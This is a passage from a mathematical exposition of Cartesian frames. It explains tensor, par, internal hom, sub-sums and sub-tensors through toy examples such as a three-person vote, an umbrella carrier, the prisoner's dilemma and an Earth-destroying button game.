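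One of the other pairs fails because it would require Luke to copy Jack's vote. Kate's frame allows this, since she would face "J and L" if Jack votes for the party and "nobody" if he votes against it. But when Kate votes for the party, Jack would need a column with JKL in the top row and K in the bottom row, and his table has no such column because every column keeps Luke's vote fixed. The voting is simultaneous, so Jack's frame has no environment in which someone reacts to him, and therefore the tensor has none either. If Luke could see Jack's ballot, we would have to add such columns to Jack's frame before forming the team.

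### The arithmetic of teams

The tensor obeys most of the usual laws of multiplication. It is commutative up to isomorphism because the definition treats Alice and Bob alike, and swapping them swaps g and h.

Tensor is also associative. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* gives the full proof, which is long, but the idea is simple. An environment for a team of three should consist of three functions, each of which takes the choices of two members and returns an environment for the remaining one, and all three must give the same world. An environment of (C ⊗ D) ⊗ G sends each pair of choices by Alice and Bob to an environment for the third agent, and each choice by the third agent to an environment for the team of Alice and Bob. An environment for that team is itself a pair of functions, and unpacking it gives the three functions just described. That description doesn't depend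 on who joined first. In the voting example, we can therefore add Luke to the team of Jack and Kate and get the frame of all three, which has eight options and only one environment, so the three of them together pick the world.

The identity for tensor is 1, the frame of a bystander with a single option and one environment for each world in W. To build an environment for the team of Alice and a bystander, we choose one of Alice's environments, e, to go with the bystander's only option. This determines the other function, which must send each of Alice's options a to the bystander's environment for the world a · e. Such a function always exists because the bystander has an environment for every world. So the team has one environment for each of Alice's, and C ⊗ 1 is C again.

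The frame 0 has no options and one environment. Tensoring any frame D with 0 gives 0, just as multiplying a number by zero gives zero. Each option of 0 ⊗ D is a pair (a, b) with a from 0 and b from D, so 0 ⊗ D has no options. It has exactly one environment because 0 has exactly one morphism to every frame.

The tensor also distributes over the sum:

(C₀ ⊕ C₁) ⊗ D ≅ (C₀ ⊗ D) ⊕ (C₁ ⊗ D).

Suppose Rebecca, who can play chess or have lunch, teams up with a friend. We get the same result whether we first form the Rebecca who can choose and then add the friend, or form a chess team and a lunch team and then combine them into an agent that can choose between them. The options match because each one pairs an option of one of the two Rebeccas with an option of the friend's. The environments match because, by the coproduct theorem, a morphism from C₀ ⊕ C₁ to D\* corresponds to a pair of morphisms,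 one from C₀ to D\* and one from C₁ to D\*, which gives one environment for each team.

Equivalent frames give equivalent teams. If C and C′ are equivalent, there are morphisms in both directions whose round trips take every option to a duplicate of itself. To get morphisms between the two teams, we apply these to Alice's option in each pair and leave Bob's unchanged. We get the backward functions by composing the team's environments with the same morphisms. A round trip then takes (a, b) to (a′, b), where a′ is a duplicate of a. These two pairs give the same world in every environment because a · h(b) = a′ · h(b). So we can merge duplicate rows and columns before forming a tensor, which saves a good deal of work.

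### Agents that overlap

Treating two agents as a team makes sense only if they are separate. A supervisor of two robots can't give the same robot two orders at once, and a similar problem should arise when the agents of two frames share a decision.

Suppose Alice can ensure S and Bob can prevent it. Then C ⊗ D has no environments. Alice has an option a whose row lies entirely inside S, and Bob has an option b whose row lies entirely outside it. If the team had an environment (g, h), the pair (a, b) would lead to the world a · h(b), which is in row a and therefore in S. That world would have to equal b ⋆ g(a), which is in row b and therefore not in S, so no such environment exists. The team has at least one option, (a, b), and a frame with options but no environments is equivalent to ⊤.

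If an agent controls some set of worlds, meaning it can both ensure and prevent that set, then the agent's tensor with itself is ⊤. For the umbrella agent U, the pair (umbrella, no umbrella) would require a world in which the agent both has and doesn't have an umbrella. ⊤ can guarantee everything vacuously, so a careless user of the theory could mistake the result for an extremely powerful team.

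Contradictory guarantees make the tensor empty, but it can also be empty without them. In the coin game, each player puts down a coin, and the worlds differ only in whether the coins match. Suppose Alice is one of the players and Bob is an agent who picks "match" or "mismatch". Alice can guarantee only the full set {match, mismatch}, so none of her guarantees contradicts one of Bob's. The tensor is still empty, because when Bob picks "match", Alice has to face a column with "match" in both rows, and her table has no such column. Her coin affects the result in every environment, so she can't form a team with an agent who settles the result alone.

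Overlap can also go unnoticed, because an agent without control over any set may have a tensor with itself that looks normal. For example, two copies of the coin player make a team with two environments, and equal choices give a match in one and a mismatch in the other. The modeller has to know whether the two frames stand for different people or for one person counted twice.

### An observer as a team of specialists

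The tensor gives another way to describe an agent who can see the weather. *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a list of the main definitions in the series, calls an agent *powerless outside* S if its choice makes no difference in any environment where at least one of its options leads outside S. An agent can observe S exactly when its frame is equivalent to the tensor of two frames, one with an agent powerless outside S and the other with an agent powerless outside the complement of S. Rohin Shah, who summarized the series in the Alignment Newsletter, describes the two agents as a team in which one tries something that works only if S holds and the other tries something that works only if it doesn't.

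In the umbrella worlds, one member of the team decides about the umbrella if it rains, and the other decides if the sun shines. Each has no influence in the other case.

| rain specialist | rain | sunny, with umbrella | sunny, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | ur | us | ns |
| **no umbrella** | nr | us | ns |

| sun specialist | sun | rainy, with umbrella | rainy, without |
|---|---|---|---|
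| **umbrella** | us | ur | nr |
| **no umbrella** | ns | ur | nr |

The team has two environments, rain and sun. If one pair of choices leads to a rainy world in a given environment, the sun specialist can't change that world, and the rain specialist can only switch it between ur and nr. So every pair leads to a rainy world in that environment, and the rain specialist's choice determines which. The same argument applies to sunny worlds, with the specialists exchanged. The tensor is therefore the table R & S from the previous section, and its four conditional policies are the specialists' four pairs of choices.

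The specialists here are one person's plans for two kinds of weather, so a "team" in the theory doesn't have to mean several people.

### Coarser worlds

All the frames in a tensor must be over the same worlds, and the result depends on how much detail those worlds include. If p is the function that maps each detailed world to its coarser description, then p(C) is the frame C after coarsening.

Coarsening is often harmless. In an example from the 2021 paper *Cartesian Frames*, an agent chooses whether to ask for chocolate, and the available snacks are only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. If the worlds include only how much the agent enjoys the snack, and the agent likes the two fruits equally, the four columns merge into two, one where chocolate is available and one where it isn't. The coarser table leaves out which fruit is available, which didn't matter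 for the decision.

Coarsening preserves sums and products. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* notes that p(C ⊕ D) is the same frame as p(C) ⊕ p(D), and p(C & D) is the same as p(C) & p(D). The columns of a sum are all the pairs of one environment from each frame, whatever the cells contain, and the cells are copied from those frames, so coarsening before or after adding gives the same result. Coarsening also preserves morphisms and equivalence between frames, because equal worlds have equal descriptions.

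Coarsening can also create new equalities, since different worlds may have the same description. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* gives an example in which this changes what an agent can observe. An AI has to say whether a number is prime. It can stay cool by saying "prime" or "not prime" without thinking. It gets hot if it computes the answer and then tells the truth or lies, or if it wastes energy and then says either. If the worlds include heat, the AI can't observe whether the number is prime, because no option combines a cool "prime" for prime numbers with a cool "not prime" for the others. If the worlds leave heat out, computing the answer and telling the truth is that combination, so the AI can observe whether the number is prime, and the coarse frame is a product even though the detailed one was not.

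Coarsening the worlds is a problem for the tensor because it can make distinct worlds equal. Each column of the tensor is a morphism, a pair of functions that satisfies a condition requiring certain worlds to be equal. Pairs that failed this condition before can meet it after coarsening, and each one that does adds a column to the team's table.

In a small example from Shah, Alice and Bob can each press a big red button, and the worlds differ only in whether the button gets pressed.

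| Alice | Bob presses | Bob doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **press** | pressed | pressed |
| **don't press** | pressed | not pressed |

Bob's frame is the same table with the names exchanged. Together, Alice and Bob have complete control of the button, so their frame should have one environment and, once duplicates are merged, two options. But the tensor has two environments. If Alice or Bob presses, the world has to be "pressed", but if neither does, both worlds satisfy the conditions. In the additional environment, the button gets pressed anyway, perhaps by a third person, whom Shah calls Charlie. The two frames don't rule Charlie out, because Alice's table shows only that something outside her may press the button, not that it has to be Bob. After merging, the tensor is the same table as Alice's own. If the worlds include who pressed, the tensor has one environment and is the team's true frame.

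The vote shows the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose the party takes place if a majority votes for it, and let the coarse worlds be Y (a party) and N (no party). Two of Jack's four columns become identical, which leaves three distinct columns.

| Jack, coarse | others both against | others split | others both for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **for** | N | Y | Y |
| **against** | N | N | Y |

Kate's coarse frame is the same table. If we form the team first, with the detailed worlds, and then coarsen, we get the correct result:

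| team first, then coarsen | Luke against | Luke for |
|---|---|---|
| **both for** | Y | Y |
| **Jack for, Kate against** | N | Y |
| **Jack against, Kate for** | N | Y |
| **both against** | N | N |

If we coarsen before forming the tensor, the conditions are much weaker. For each of Kate's votes, the team's environment must give Jack one of the columns in his table, and for each of Jack's votes, it must give Kate one of the columns in hers. The only column of Ys and Ns missing from those tables is the one where voting for the party prevents it. So the tensor has six environments, which are all the rules that turn two votes into an outcome without a vote for the party ever preventing it.

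| coarsen first, then tensor | never | both needed | Kate decides | Jack decides | one is enough | always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **both for** | N | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| **Jack for, Kate against** | N | N | N | Y | Y | Y |
| **Jack against, Kate for** | N | N | Y | N | Y | Y |
| **both against** | N | N | N | N | N | Y |

This table includes both columns of the correct table, "both needed" (Luke votes against) and "one is enough" (Luke votes for). The other four columns are impossible under majority rule. Jack is a dictator in one, Kate is a dictator in another, and neither of their votes matters in the remaining two.

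*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* describes a second voting system, which shows that a cleverer definition of the tensor could not avoid the extra columns. After the three vote, someone flips a coin. On heads the majority wins as before, and on tails one of the three, chosen at random, becomes dictator. Jack's coarse frame still has the same three columns. His vote matters if he is the dictator, or if the majority decides and the others are split. Otherwise the party happens or doesn't, whatever he does. Kate's frame is also unchanged. But all six columns are now possible, because Luke as dictator gives "never" and "always", and Jack and Kate as dictators give the columns named after them.

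The two voting systems thus produce the same pair of coarse frames, up to equivalence, but different teams. An operation that takes only those frames as input returns the same answer for both systems, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. The tensor includes every environment the two frames allow, which is right for the coin system but too many for simple majority rule. It also can't distinguish Jack's teammate from Jack, because pairing either one's coarse frame with itself gives the same six columns. With the detailed worlds, the tensor of Jack with himself would have been empty, because he controls his own vote.

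The extra columns can make the tensor of coarse frames understate what the team can guarantee, but never overstate it. Coarsening keeps every morphism, so this tensor contains all the columns of the true team and possibly more. More columns make an agent weaker, as they did for the driver who hadn't heard the radio. Because of the column "never", Jack and Kate can't guarantee a party even when both vote for one. The sub-tensor lets someone who knows the voting rule delete the columns the rule excludes, but that knowledge has to come from outside the two frames.

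## Par and internal hom: the dual of a team, and a team with a member missing

Two agents who share no decisions can form a team, and the tensor gives the team's frame. Linear logic pairs the tensor with another multiplicative operation, *par*, whose symbol is ⅋. We get par from the tensor in the same way as we got the product from the sum, by transposing both tables, combining them, and transposing the result:

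C ⅋ D = (C\* ⊗ D\*)\*.

Let Alice be the agent of C = (A, E, ·) and Bob the agent of D = (B, F, ⋆). The options of C\* ⊗ D\* are the pairs in E × F, and its environments are the morphisms from C\* to the dual of D\*, which is D. The last transposition swaps these, so the options of C ⅋ D are the morphisms (g, h) from C\* to D, and its environments are the pairs (e, f) in E × F. Option (g, h) and environment (e, f) produce the world h(f) · e, which equals g(e) ⋆ f.

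An environment of the par is any pair of one environment of Alice's and one of Bob's. An option is a pair of functions (g, h), where g picks an option for Bob based on Alice's environment, and h picks an option for Alice based on Bob's. For every pair of environments, Alice's option in her environment must lead to the same world as Bob's option in his.

### What two teams have in common

Garrabrant admits that par is much less intuitive than the tensor, but the vote on the party provides a case where it makes sense. Suppose Jack and Kate form one team, and Kate and Luke form another. The tensor of these teams has no environments, because Kate belongs to both and could receive contradictory orders. Their par is Kate's own frame:

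(Jack ⊗ Kate) ⅋ (Kate ⊗ Luke) ≅ Kate.

We already know the team of Jack and Kate is the dual of Luke's frame, and by symmetry the team of Kate and Luke is the dual of Jack's. Transposing the two teams therefore gives Luke's and Jack's frames. The tensor of these two frames is the team of Luke and Jack, which is the dual of Kate's frame, so transposing it gives Kate's frame.

The same reasoning works for sets of people, because the people in both teams are everyone except those missing from at least one of them. So the tensor joins agents that don't overlap, while par finds the overlap of agents that together cover everything. The identity for par, ⊥ (the dual of 1), also fits this reading, because ⊥ is an agent that picks the world, and Kate's overlap with that agent is just Kate.

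Few pairs of agents control everything between them. An option of C ⅋ D is a morphism from C\* to D, so by the strategy-stealing result, one exists only if Bob can guarantee everything that Alice's environment can. Suppose some fact, such as whether it rains, depends on neither of them. Then C has a column in which it rains whatever Alice does, and D has a column in which it stays dry whatever Bob does. C\* can ensure rain and D can't, so the par has no options. With no options to distinguish them, all its columns are duplicates, so it collapses to 0.

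For the umbrella agent U, the options of U ⅋ U are the morphisms from U\* to U. We saw earlier that there are none, so the table for U ⅋ U has four environments and no rows. Jack ⅋ Kate has no options either, because neither controls Luke's vote.

Simple examples tend to involve small agents in a large environment. It's easy to think of two such agents that don't overlap, but much harder to think of two that together leave nothing out. Garrabrant expected to use par rarely and included it for completeness.

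### Removing a player

The *internal hom* C ⊸ D, also called "lollipop", is a frame whose options are the morphisms from C to D:

C ⊸ D = (hom(C, D), A × F, ⋄), where (g, h) ⋄ (a, f) = g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f).

Garrabrant reads this as D with a C-shaped hole in it. Suppose D is the frame of a football team, C is the frame of one of its players, and we remove that player. The player is now part of the incomplete team's environment, so each environment is a pair (a, f), where a is the player's choice and f is everything the full team would face, such as the opponents and the weather. An option of the incomplete team is a way for the player to fit back in. For each choice the player might make, g gives what the full team does, and for each environment of the full team, h gives what the player faces.

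We can test this reading by removing Jack from the team of Jack and Kate. If Jack votes for the party, every resulting world contains J, so g must map that vote to a team option in which he votes for the party. Likewise, g must map his vote against the party to a team option in which he votes against it. Only Kate's vote is left open, and it can't depend on Jack's, because the other votes are fixed within each column of Jack's table. So there are two morphisms, one for each way Kate can vote.

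| Jack ⊸ (Jack ⊗ Kate) | Jack and Luke against | only Jack for | only Luke for | Jack and Luke for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kate for** | K | JK | KL | JKL |
| **Kate against** | none | J | L | JL |

This is Kate's frame, as it should be.

The reading is less reliable when the worlds are coarse. Suppose they specify only whether the party takes place, and we remove Jack from the correct coarse table for the team. The result has six distinct options instead of Kate's two. One of them guarantees that there is no party, however Jack and Luke vote, which Kate can't do alone. The corresponding morphism sends both of Jack's votes to the team option "both against", and both of Luke's votes to the column where Kate and Luke vote against. This changes Jack's vote when he votes for the party, but the coarse worlds don't specify his vote, so the morphism condition still holds.

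This error is the opposite of the tensor's. Coarsening creates extra morphisms, which are environments in a tensor and can make a team look too weak. In an internal hom they are options, so they can make the rest of a team look too strong.

### Three identities, and the umbrella again

The internal hom is a tensor in disguise:

C ⊸ D ≅ (C ⊗ D\*)\*.

The options of C ⊗ D\* are the pairs in A × F, and its environments are the morphisms from C to D, since D\*\* = D. Transposing it gives C ⊸ D, which has options hom(C, D), environments A × F, and the same worlds in the cells. By the definition of par, C ⊸ D is also C\* ⅋ D.

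Removing a bystander changes nothing:

1 ⊸ C ≅ (1 ⊗ C\*)\* ≅ C\*\* ≅ C.

The middle step holds because 1 is the identity for the tensor. We can also check the result directly, since there is exactly one morphism from 1 to C for each option of C.

Removing an agent from ⊥, the agent that picks the world, leaves the removed agent's environment:

C ⊸ ⊥ ≅ (C ⊗ ⊥\*)\* = (C ⊗ 1)\* ≅ C\*.

As *Cartesian Frames* explains, the morphisms from C to ⊥ correspond exactly to the environments of C. The morphism for an environment e sends each option a to the world a · e. We could therefore define the dual of a frame as what remains of an all-powerful agent after we remove the frame's own agent.

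For the umbrella agent, 1 ⊸ U is U again, with the options "umbrella" and "no umbrella". U ⊸ ⊥ is the frame of the weather, with the options "rain" and "sun".

We can use the formula C ⊸ D ≅ (C ⊗ D\*)\* to compare U ⊸ U with U ⊗ U\*, the team of the umbrella carrier and the weather. Both depend on the morphisms from U to itself. As with the mining robot, each of the four worlds appears in only one cell, so the identity is the only such morphism.

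U ⊗ U\* therefore has four options and one environment. If W contains only the four umbrella worlds, this is ⊥, because the carrier and the weather together fix the world. U ⊸ U is the transposed table:

| U ⊸ U | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **identity** | ur | us | nr | ns |

Removing the umbrella carrier from itself gives 1, where nobody is left to make a choice and the remaining "agent" can only watch.

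An agent minus itself can still have power, though. The player in the coin game has two morphisms to itself, the identity and one that turns over both coins, which doesn't affect whether they match. So the remaining agent can choose whether to turn over the missing player's coin, and after merging duplicates, its table is the same as the coin player's. Whether removing an agent removes its power depends on how much detail the worlds include.

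### The strongest teammate

The tensor and the internal hom are related much as multiplication and division are. For any three frames C, D and X,

morphisms from C ⊗ D to X correspond one-to-one to morphisms from C to D ⊸ X.

nLab's *Chu construction* leaves the proof as an exercise, but it is short. Let X = (P, Q, •). A morphism from C ⊗ D to X has to send each pair of options (a, b) to an option in P. It also has to send each environment q in Q to an environment of the team, which is itself a pair of functions, A → F and B → E. Altogether, then, the morphism consists of three functions,

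k: A × B → P, l: A × Q → F, and m: B × Q → E,

such that k(a, b) • q = b ⋆ l(a, q) = a · m(b, q) for all a, b and q.

A morphism from C to D ⊸ X sends each option a to a morphism from D to X, which is a pair of functions B → P and Q → F. Over all a, these functions give k and l. The morphism also sends each environment (b, q) of D ⊸ X to an environment in E, and this map is m. Both kinds of morphism must satisfy the same conditions, so they contain the same information in a different arrangement.

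D ⊸ X is the strongest agent that can team up with D's agent without the team becoming stronger than X's agent. If C ⊗ D has a morphism to X, then C has a morphism to D ⊸ X, so any such teammate C is at most as strong as D ⊸ X. D ⊸ X is itself such a teammate, because its identity morphism corresponds to a morphism from (D ⊸ X) ⊗ D to X. For example, if X is the team of Jack and Kate, then Kate is the strongest agent that can join Jack without the resulting team becoming stronger than X.

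If X is ⊥, then D ⊸ X is D\*. The morphisms from C ⊗ D to ⊥ are the environments of C ⊗ D, and they correspond to the morphisms from C to D\*. A team is therefore possible, in the sense of having an environment, exactly when there is a morphism from C to D\*, which means that D's environment is at least as strong as C's agent. For example, an agent can join the umbrella carrier only if the weather could do everything that agent can.

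Category theorists call this structure a *star-autonomous category*. nLab's entry of that name defines it as a category with a commutative tensor that has an identity, an internal hom that satisfies the correspondence above, and a "dualizing" object ⊥. An object ⊥ is dualizing if the standard morphism from A to (A ⊸ ⊥) ⊸ ⊥ is an isomorphism for every A. For frames, A ⊸ ⊥ is the transposed table, and transposing twice restores the original.

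Finite-dimensional vector spaces also form a star-autonomous category, but there the dual of A ⊗ B is A\* ⊗ B\*, so the tensor and par coincide. For frames they can be as different as possible. U ⊗ U\* is ⊥, while U ⅋ U\* is 1, which means that the carrier and the weather control everything as a team but have nothing in common.

### Linear logic and who chooses

The mathematician Michael Barr studied star-autonomous categories in a 1979 book, whose appendix presents the construction by Barr's student Po-Hsiang Chu. Barr (1999), in *∗-Autonomous categories and linear logic*, notes that these categories model a large part of linear logic, though not quite all of it. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist who works on Chu spaces, recalls that Barr noticed the connection in 1987, during a talk by Jean-Yves Girard, who invented linear logic.

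The logic can also be read in terms of who makes which choice. Blass's *Is game semantics necessary?* treats a formula as a protocol between a server, which provides data, and a client, which requests it. The server corresponds to the agent of a frame and the client to the environment.

| Operation | Agents | Server and client |
|---|---|---|
| **C ⊕ D** | The agent chooses which situation to be in | The server chooses which kind of data to provide |
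| **C & D** | The environment chooses, and the agent is ready for either | The client chooses which kind of data to receive |
| **C ⊗ D** | Two agents without overlap act as a team | The server provides both, and when both protocols await the client, the client chooses where to act |
| **C ⅋ D** | The overlap of two agents that together cover everything | The server provides both, and when both protocols await the server, the server chooses where to act |

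The internal hom fits this picture well. In Blass's account, a server for A ⊸ B provides data of type B, and its client must supply a server for A as input. Likewise, the environment of C ⊸ D must supply an option of C, which is the missing player's choice. The identity morphism in U ⊸ U corresponds to a strategy in which the server just copies the client's moves from one protocol to the other.

Par is awkward in both interpretations. Blass finds it "rather unnatural in computational terms" because it lets the server make choices that servers don't ordinarily make. Logicians usually treat par as a kind of "or", but the server provides both kinds of data, so par behaves more like an "and". For agents, the idea of an overlap explains the par of two teams of voters, but it explains little about the many pairs of agents whose par is 0.

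In ordinary logic, "A and B" implies A. Linear logic keeps this rule for & but not for ⊗, and the agency reading gives an intuitive reason why. For frames, there is always a projection morphism from C & D to C. A morphism from C ⊗ D to C would mean that one member of a team is at least as strong as the whole team, which is usually false. For example, the umbrella carrier and the weather can together guarantee the world ur, but the carrier alone can't.

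The two interpretations differ in how they handle time. In *Sequentiality vs. Concurrency in Games and Logic*, Abramsky (2011) shows that when games have strict turns, the result of chaining strategies together can depend on how we group them. Chaining strategies is the equivalent of composing morphisms. Suppose we chain three strategies, where the first and last are each ready to open in their own game and the middle one has to wait for its opponent. If we combine the first two, the result has to wait, so the last strategy makes the opening move. If we combine the last two, that result has to wait, so the first strategy opens instead. This can't happen with morphisms between frames, because they are functions and have no opening moves. But a frame also has no built-in record of which teammate acts first.

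## Sub-sums and sub-tensors: removing environments that do not fit the situation

The sum and the tensor contain every environment their definitions allow. Some of these environments may be impossible in a particular situation, and are then called *spurious*. Garrabrant shows the problem with two games, one for each operation, and solves it by defining versions of the sum and tensor that leave out some columns.

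### Bob's move in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Let the worlds be Alice's payoffs, from 0 to 3.

| Alice | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **defect** | 3 | 1 |

An Alice who has committed to cooperating has only the top row, (2 0), and an Alice who has committed to defecting has only the bottom row, (3 1). The real Alice can do either, but her frame is not the sum of these two. The environments of a sum are pairs, one from each frame, so the sum has four environments, while her frame has two.

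| (2 0) ⊕ (3 1) | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The last two columns are spurious because we have assumed that the players move simultaneously, and Bob can't copy or oppose a move he doesn't see. The sum is still correct for the two original frames, since neither (2 0) nor (3 1) specifies whether Bob sees Alice's move. If he moves second and sees it, he has four policies, and the sum is exactly Alice's frame.

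In every column of the original table, Alice gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, which is the usual argument for defecting. The argument no longer works with the extra columns, because in the column "Bob copies Alice" she gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

Describing the worlds in more detail would not remove these columns. The four payoffs already determine both players' moves, and a sum includes every pair of environments anyway.

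### A button that destroys the Earth

In the second game, two players each have a button that destroys the Earth, and one press is enough. Each player has this frame:

| one player | other presses | other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **press** | destroyed | destroyed |
| **don't press** | destroyed | survives |

This is the same table as that of Shah's red button, with different worlds, so the tensor again has two columns.

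| tensor of the two players | no other danger | destroyed regardless |
|---|---|---|
| **both press** | destroyed | destroyed |
| **only the first presses** | destroyed | destroyed |
| **only the second presses** | destroyed | destroyed |
| **neither presses** | survives | destroyed |

If there are only two players, the right-hand column is spurious. If a third player, like Charlie in Shah's example, also has a button, both columns are possible and the tensor is the correct frame for the first two. A player's own table is the same in both cases once we merge duplicates.

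For the team, though, the third player makes a large difference. Two players alone with the buttons can guarantee the Earth's survival by not pressing them, but they lose that guarantee when the extra column is added.

### Deleting columns while keeping the components

The definitions let us delete columns we consider impossible, but only if we can still recover both of the frames we combined from what is left. If we deleted too many, the table would no longer be related to those frames. For example, if we kept only "Bob cooperates" in the dilemma, we would be assuming something about Bob that neither original frame includes.

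Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). A *sub-sum* of C and D is a frame (A ⊔ B, X, ⋄), where X is a subset of the environments of C ⊕ D, the cells are the same as in C ⊕ D, and

(A, X, ⋄) ≃ C and (B, X, ⋄) ≃ D.

If we delete all of D's rows, we get C up to equivalence, and if we delete all of C's rows, we get D.

A *sub-tensor* of C and D is a frame (A × B, X, ⋄), where X is a subset of the environments of C ⊗ D, the cells are the same as in C ⊗ D, and

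(A, B × X, ⋄₁) ≃ C and (B, A × X, ⋄₂) ≃ D,

where a ⋄₁ (b, x) and b ⋄₂ (a, x) are both the world (a, b) ⋄ x.

We recover the components differently here because both agents in a team act. To get Alice's frame back, we move Bob's choices into the columns instead of deleting them. Each of Alice's possible environments is then a pair (b, x), where b is what Bob does and x is what the rest of the world does.

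*Cartesian Frames Definitions* writes C ⊞ D for the set of all sub-sums of C and D, and C ⊠ D for the set of all sub-tensors. These are sets of frames, whereas C ⊕ D and C ⊗ D are single frames.

The conditions require equivalence rather than equality because combining frames creates duplicates. For example, the top row of the four-column sum above is 2, 0, 2, 0, which becomes (2 0) when we merge its repeated columns.

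For finite tables, the conditions hold exactly when every distinct column of each component appears at least once in the recovered table, which is easier to check. The recovered version of C can contain only columns of C, possibly with repeats. If all of C's columns appear, the two tables differ only by duplicates, so they are equivalent. If one is missing, the recovered table has fewer distinct columns than C, and merging duplicates cannot make the two the same.

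### The seven sub-sums of the dilemma

The sum of the two committed Alices has four columns, so there are 2⁴ = 16 sets of columns we could keep. A set gives a sub-sum exactly when its top row contains both 2 and 0 and its bottom row contains both 3 and 1.

| Columns kept | Number of sets | Sub-sums | Why the others fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | one payoff is missing |
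| 1 | 4 | 0 | two payoffs are missing |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | all four are missing |
| **total** | **16** | **7** | |

Each payoff appears in exactly two columns of the sum. Deleting one column therefore never removes a payoff, so all four sets of three columns pass. Deleting two columns removes a payoff when they are the two that contain it, which happens in four cases, one for each payoff. For instance, if we keep only "Bob cooperates" and "Bob copies Alice", the payoff 0 disappears, and Alice can be sure that Bob will cooperate if she does, which the frame (2 0) doesn't guarantee.

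Two pairs of columns remain. One is "Bob cooperates" and "Bob defects", which gives Alice's original frame. So her frame is a sub-sum of her two commitments, even though it is not their sum. The other pair is "Bob copies Alice" and "Bob does the opposite", which describes a Bob who sees Alice's move and always bases his own on it. This pair is also compatible with both components. The condition rules out tables that contradict the components, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining tables is true.

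No two of the seven are equivalent, but Alice can guarantee the same things in all of them. Cooperating guarantees a payoff of 0 or 2, and defecting guarantees 1 or 3. In general, the agent of any sub-sum of C and D can ensure exactly what C's agent or D's agent can ensure, because each row of the sub-sum belongs either to the part equivalent to C or to the part equivalent to D, and equivalent frames have the same ensurable sets.

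The seven frames differ in strength as measured by morphisms. There is a morphism from the full sum to each sub-sum, which sends every option to itself and every remaining column to itself. This fits the earlier result that the sum is the weakest agent at least as strong as both components, because the sum leaves the environment as free as possible to respond differently in the two situations. There is no morphism from Alice's original frame to the full sum, because it would have to send the column "Bob copies Alice" to a column with 2 above 1, and her frame has none.

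### Rebecca's opponent

Environments can be spurious even when the other player sees everything relevant. Rebecca's opponent can see whether she plays chess or has lunch, and all four columns in the sum of those two frames made sense. But suppose we know the opponent is either stern or easygoing. A stern opponent plays boldly if she chooses chess and protests if she has lunch, while an easygoing one plays cautiously and joins her for lunch.

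| Rebecca | stern | easygoing |
|---|---|---|
| **king's pawn** | k₁ | k₂ |
| **queen's pawn** | q₁ | q₂ |
| **pie** | p₁ | p₂ |
| **toast** | t₁ | t₂ |

This is a sub-sum because it contains both columns of the chess frame and both columns of the lunch frame. The two deleted columns were impossible because the opponent's character links the responses to chess and to lunch.

The number of ways to link two situations grows quickly with the number of environments. If each component has three distinct environments, their sum has nine columns, and 265 of the 512 subsets of those columns give sub-sums.

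### The two sub-tensors of the Earth game

The tensor in the Earth game has two columns, so there are only four sets to check.

If we keep only "no other danger", the first player's environments are the second player's two choices. If the second player presses, the Earth is destroyed whatever the first player does. If the second player doesn't press, the Earth survives unless the first player presses. This is the first player's original table, and we recover the second player's table in the same way, so we have a sub-tensor.

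If we keep both columns, the first player faces four environments, because each of the second player's choices can go with either column.

| first player | other presses, no other danger | other doesn't, no other danger | other presses, destroyed regardless | other doesn't, destroyed regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **press** | destroyed | destroyed | destroyed | destroyed |
| **don't press** | destroyed | survives | destroyed | destroyed |

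Three of these columns are identical, and merging them again gives the original table. So the full tensor is a sub-tensor too.

If we keep only "destroyed regardless", no cell contains the world "survives", so we can't recover a table that contains it. The same is true if we keep no columns. The Earth game therefore has exactly two sub-tensors, one for two players and one for three or more.

Unlike the seven sub-sums of the dilemma, these two frames have different ensurable sets, because only the two-player team can guarantee survival. Each row of a sub-sum belongs to one component, which determines the worlds in that row. A row of a sub-tensor combines a choice by each agent, and neither component alone determines the worlds in it.

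### When there is no sub-tensor

If C and D each have at least one environment, their sum is one of their sub-sums. Every environment of C and every environment of D appears in some pair, so we can recover both components.

The tensor is not always a sub-tensor, and sometimes no sub-tensor exists. For example, the tensor of the umbrella agent U with itself has no environments. Its table therefore has no cells, and we cannot recover U from it, since U's table has four cells.

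A tensor that has environments can also fail. Suppose W contains the four umbrella worlds and a fifth world, m, in which a meteor destroys the earth. The bystander frame 1 has one environment for each of the five worlds. Since 1 is the identity for the tensor, U ⊗ 1 is U, which contains only the four umbrella worlds. We can recover U from this but not the bystander, because the column for m is missing. The meteor is possible in the bystander's frame but not in the umbrella agent's. If we use a bystander with only the four umbrella worlds as columns, the tensor is still U and we can recover both components.

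Deleting more columns can't help in such a case, since it can't restore a missing column. So for finite tables, either the whole tensor is a sub-tensor or there are none. This gives a check on whether two frames can describe two members of one team in a single situation. It doesn't catch every mistake, since the coin player's tensor with itself passes even if both frames stand for the same person.

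### Order, duplicates and subagents

Both constructions are commutative. Swapping C and D only changes the labels, so it matches each sub-sum of C and D with an isomorphic sub-sum of D and C, and likewise for sub-tensors.

Sub-sums also respect equivalence. If C′ ≃ C and D′ ≃ D, then every sub-sum of C and D is equivalent to some sub-sum of C′ and D′. The equivalences come with functions that translate environments of C into environments of C′, and environments of D into environments of D′. For each pair (e, f) in the original sub-sum, we translate both halves, and we keep exactly the resulting pairs. A translated environment gives an option of C′ the same world that the original environment gave the corresponding option of C, and the same holds for D′ and D. The new table therefore has the same rows and columns as the old one, apart from duplicates. Both components can still be recovered,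 because the part that comes from C′ is equivalent to the part that came from C, and likewise for D′ and D.

The proof for sub-tensors is similar, but an environment is now a morphism from C to D\*. We translate it by composing it with the equivalences on either side:

C′ → C → D\* → D′\*.

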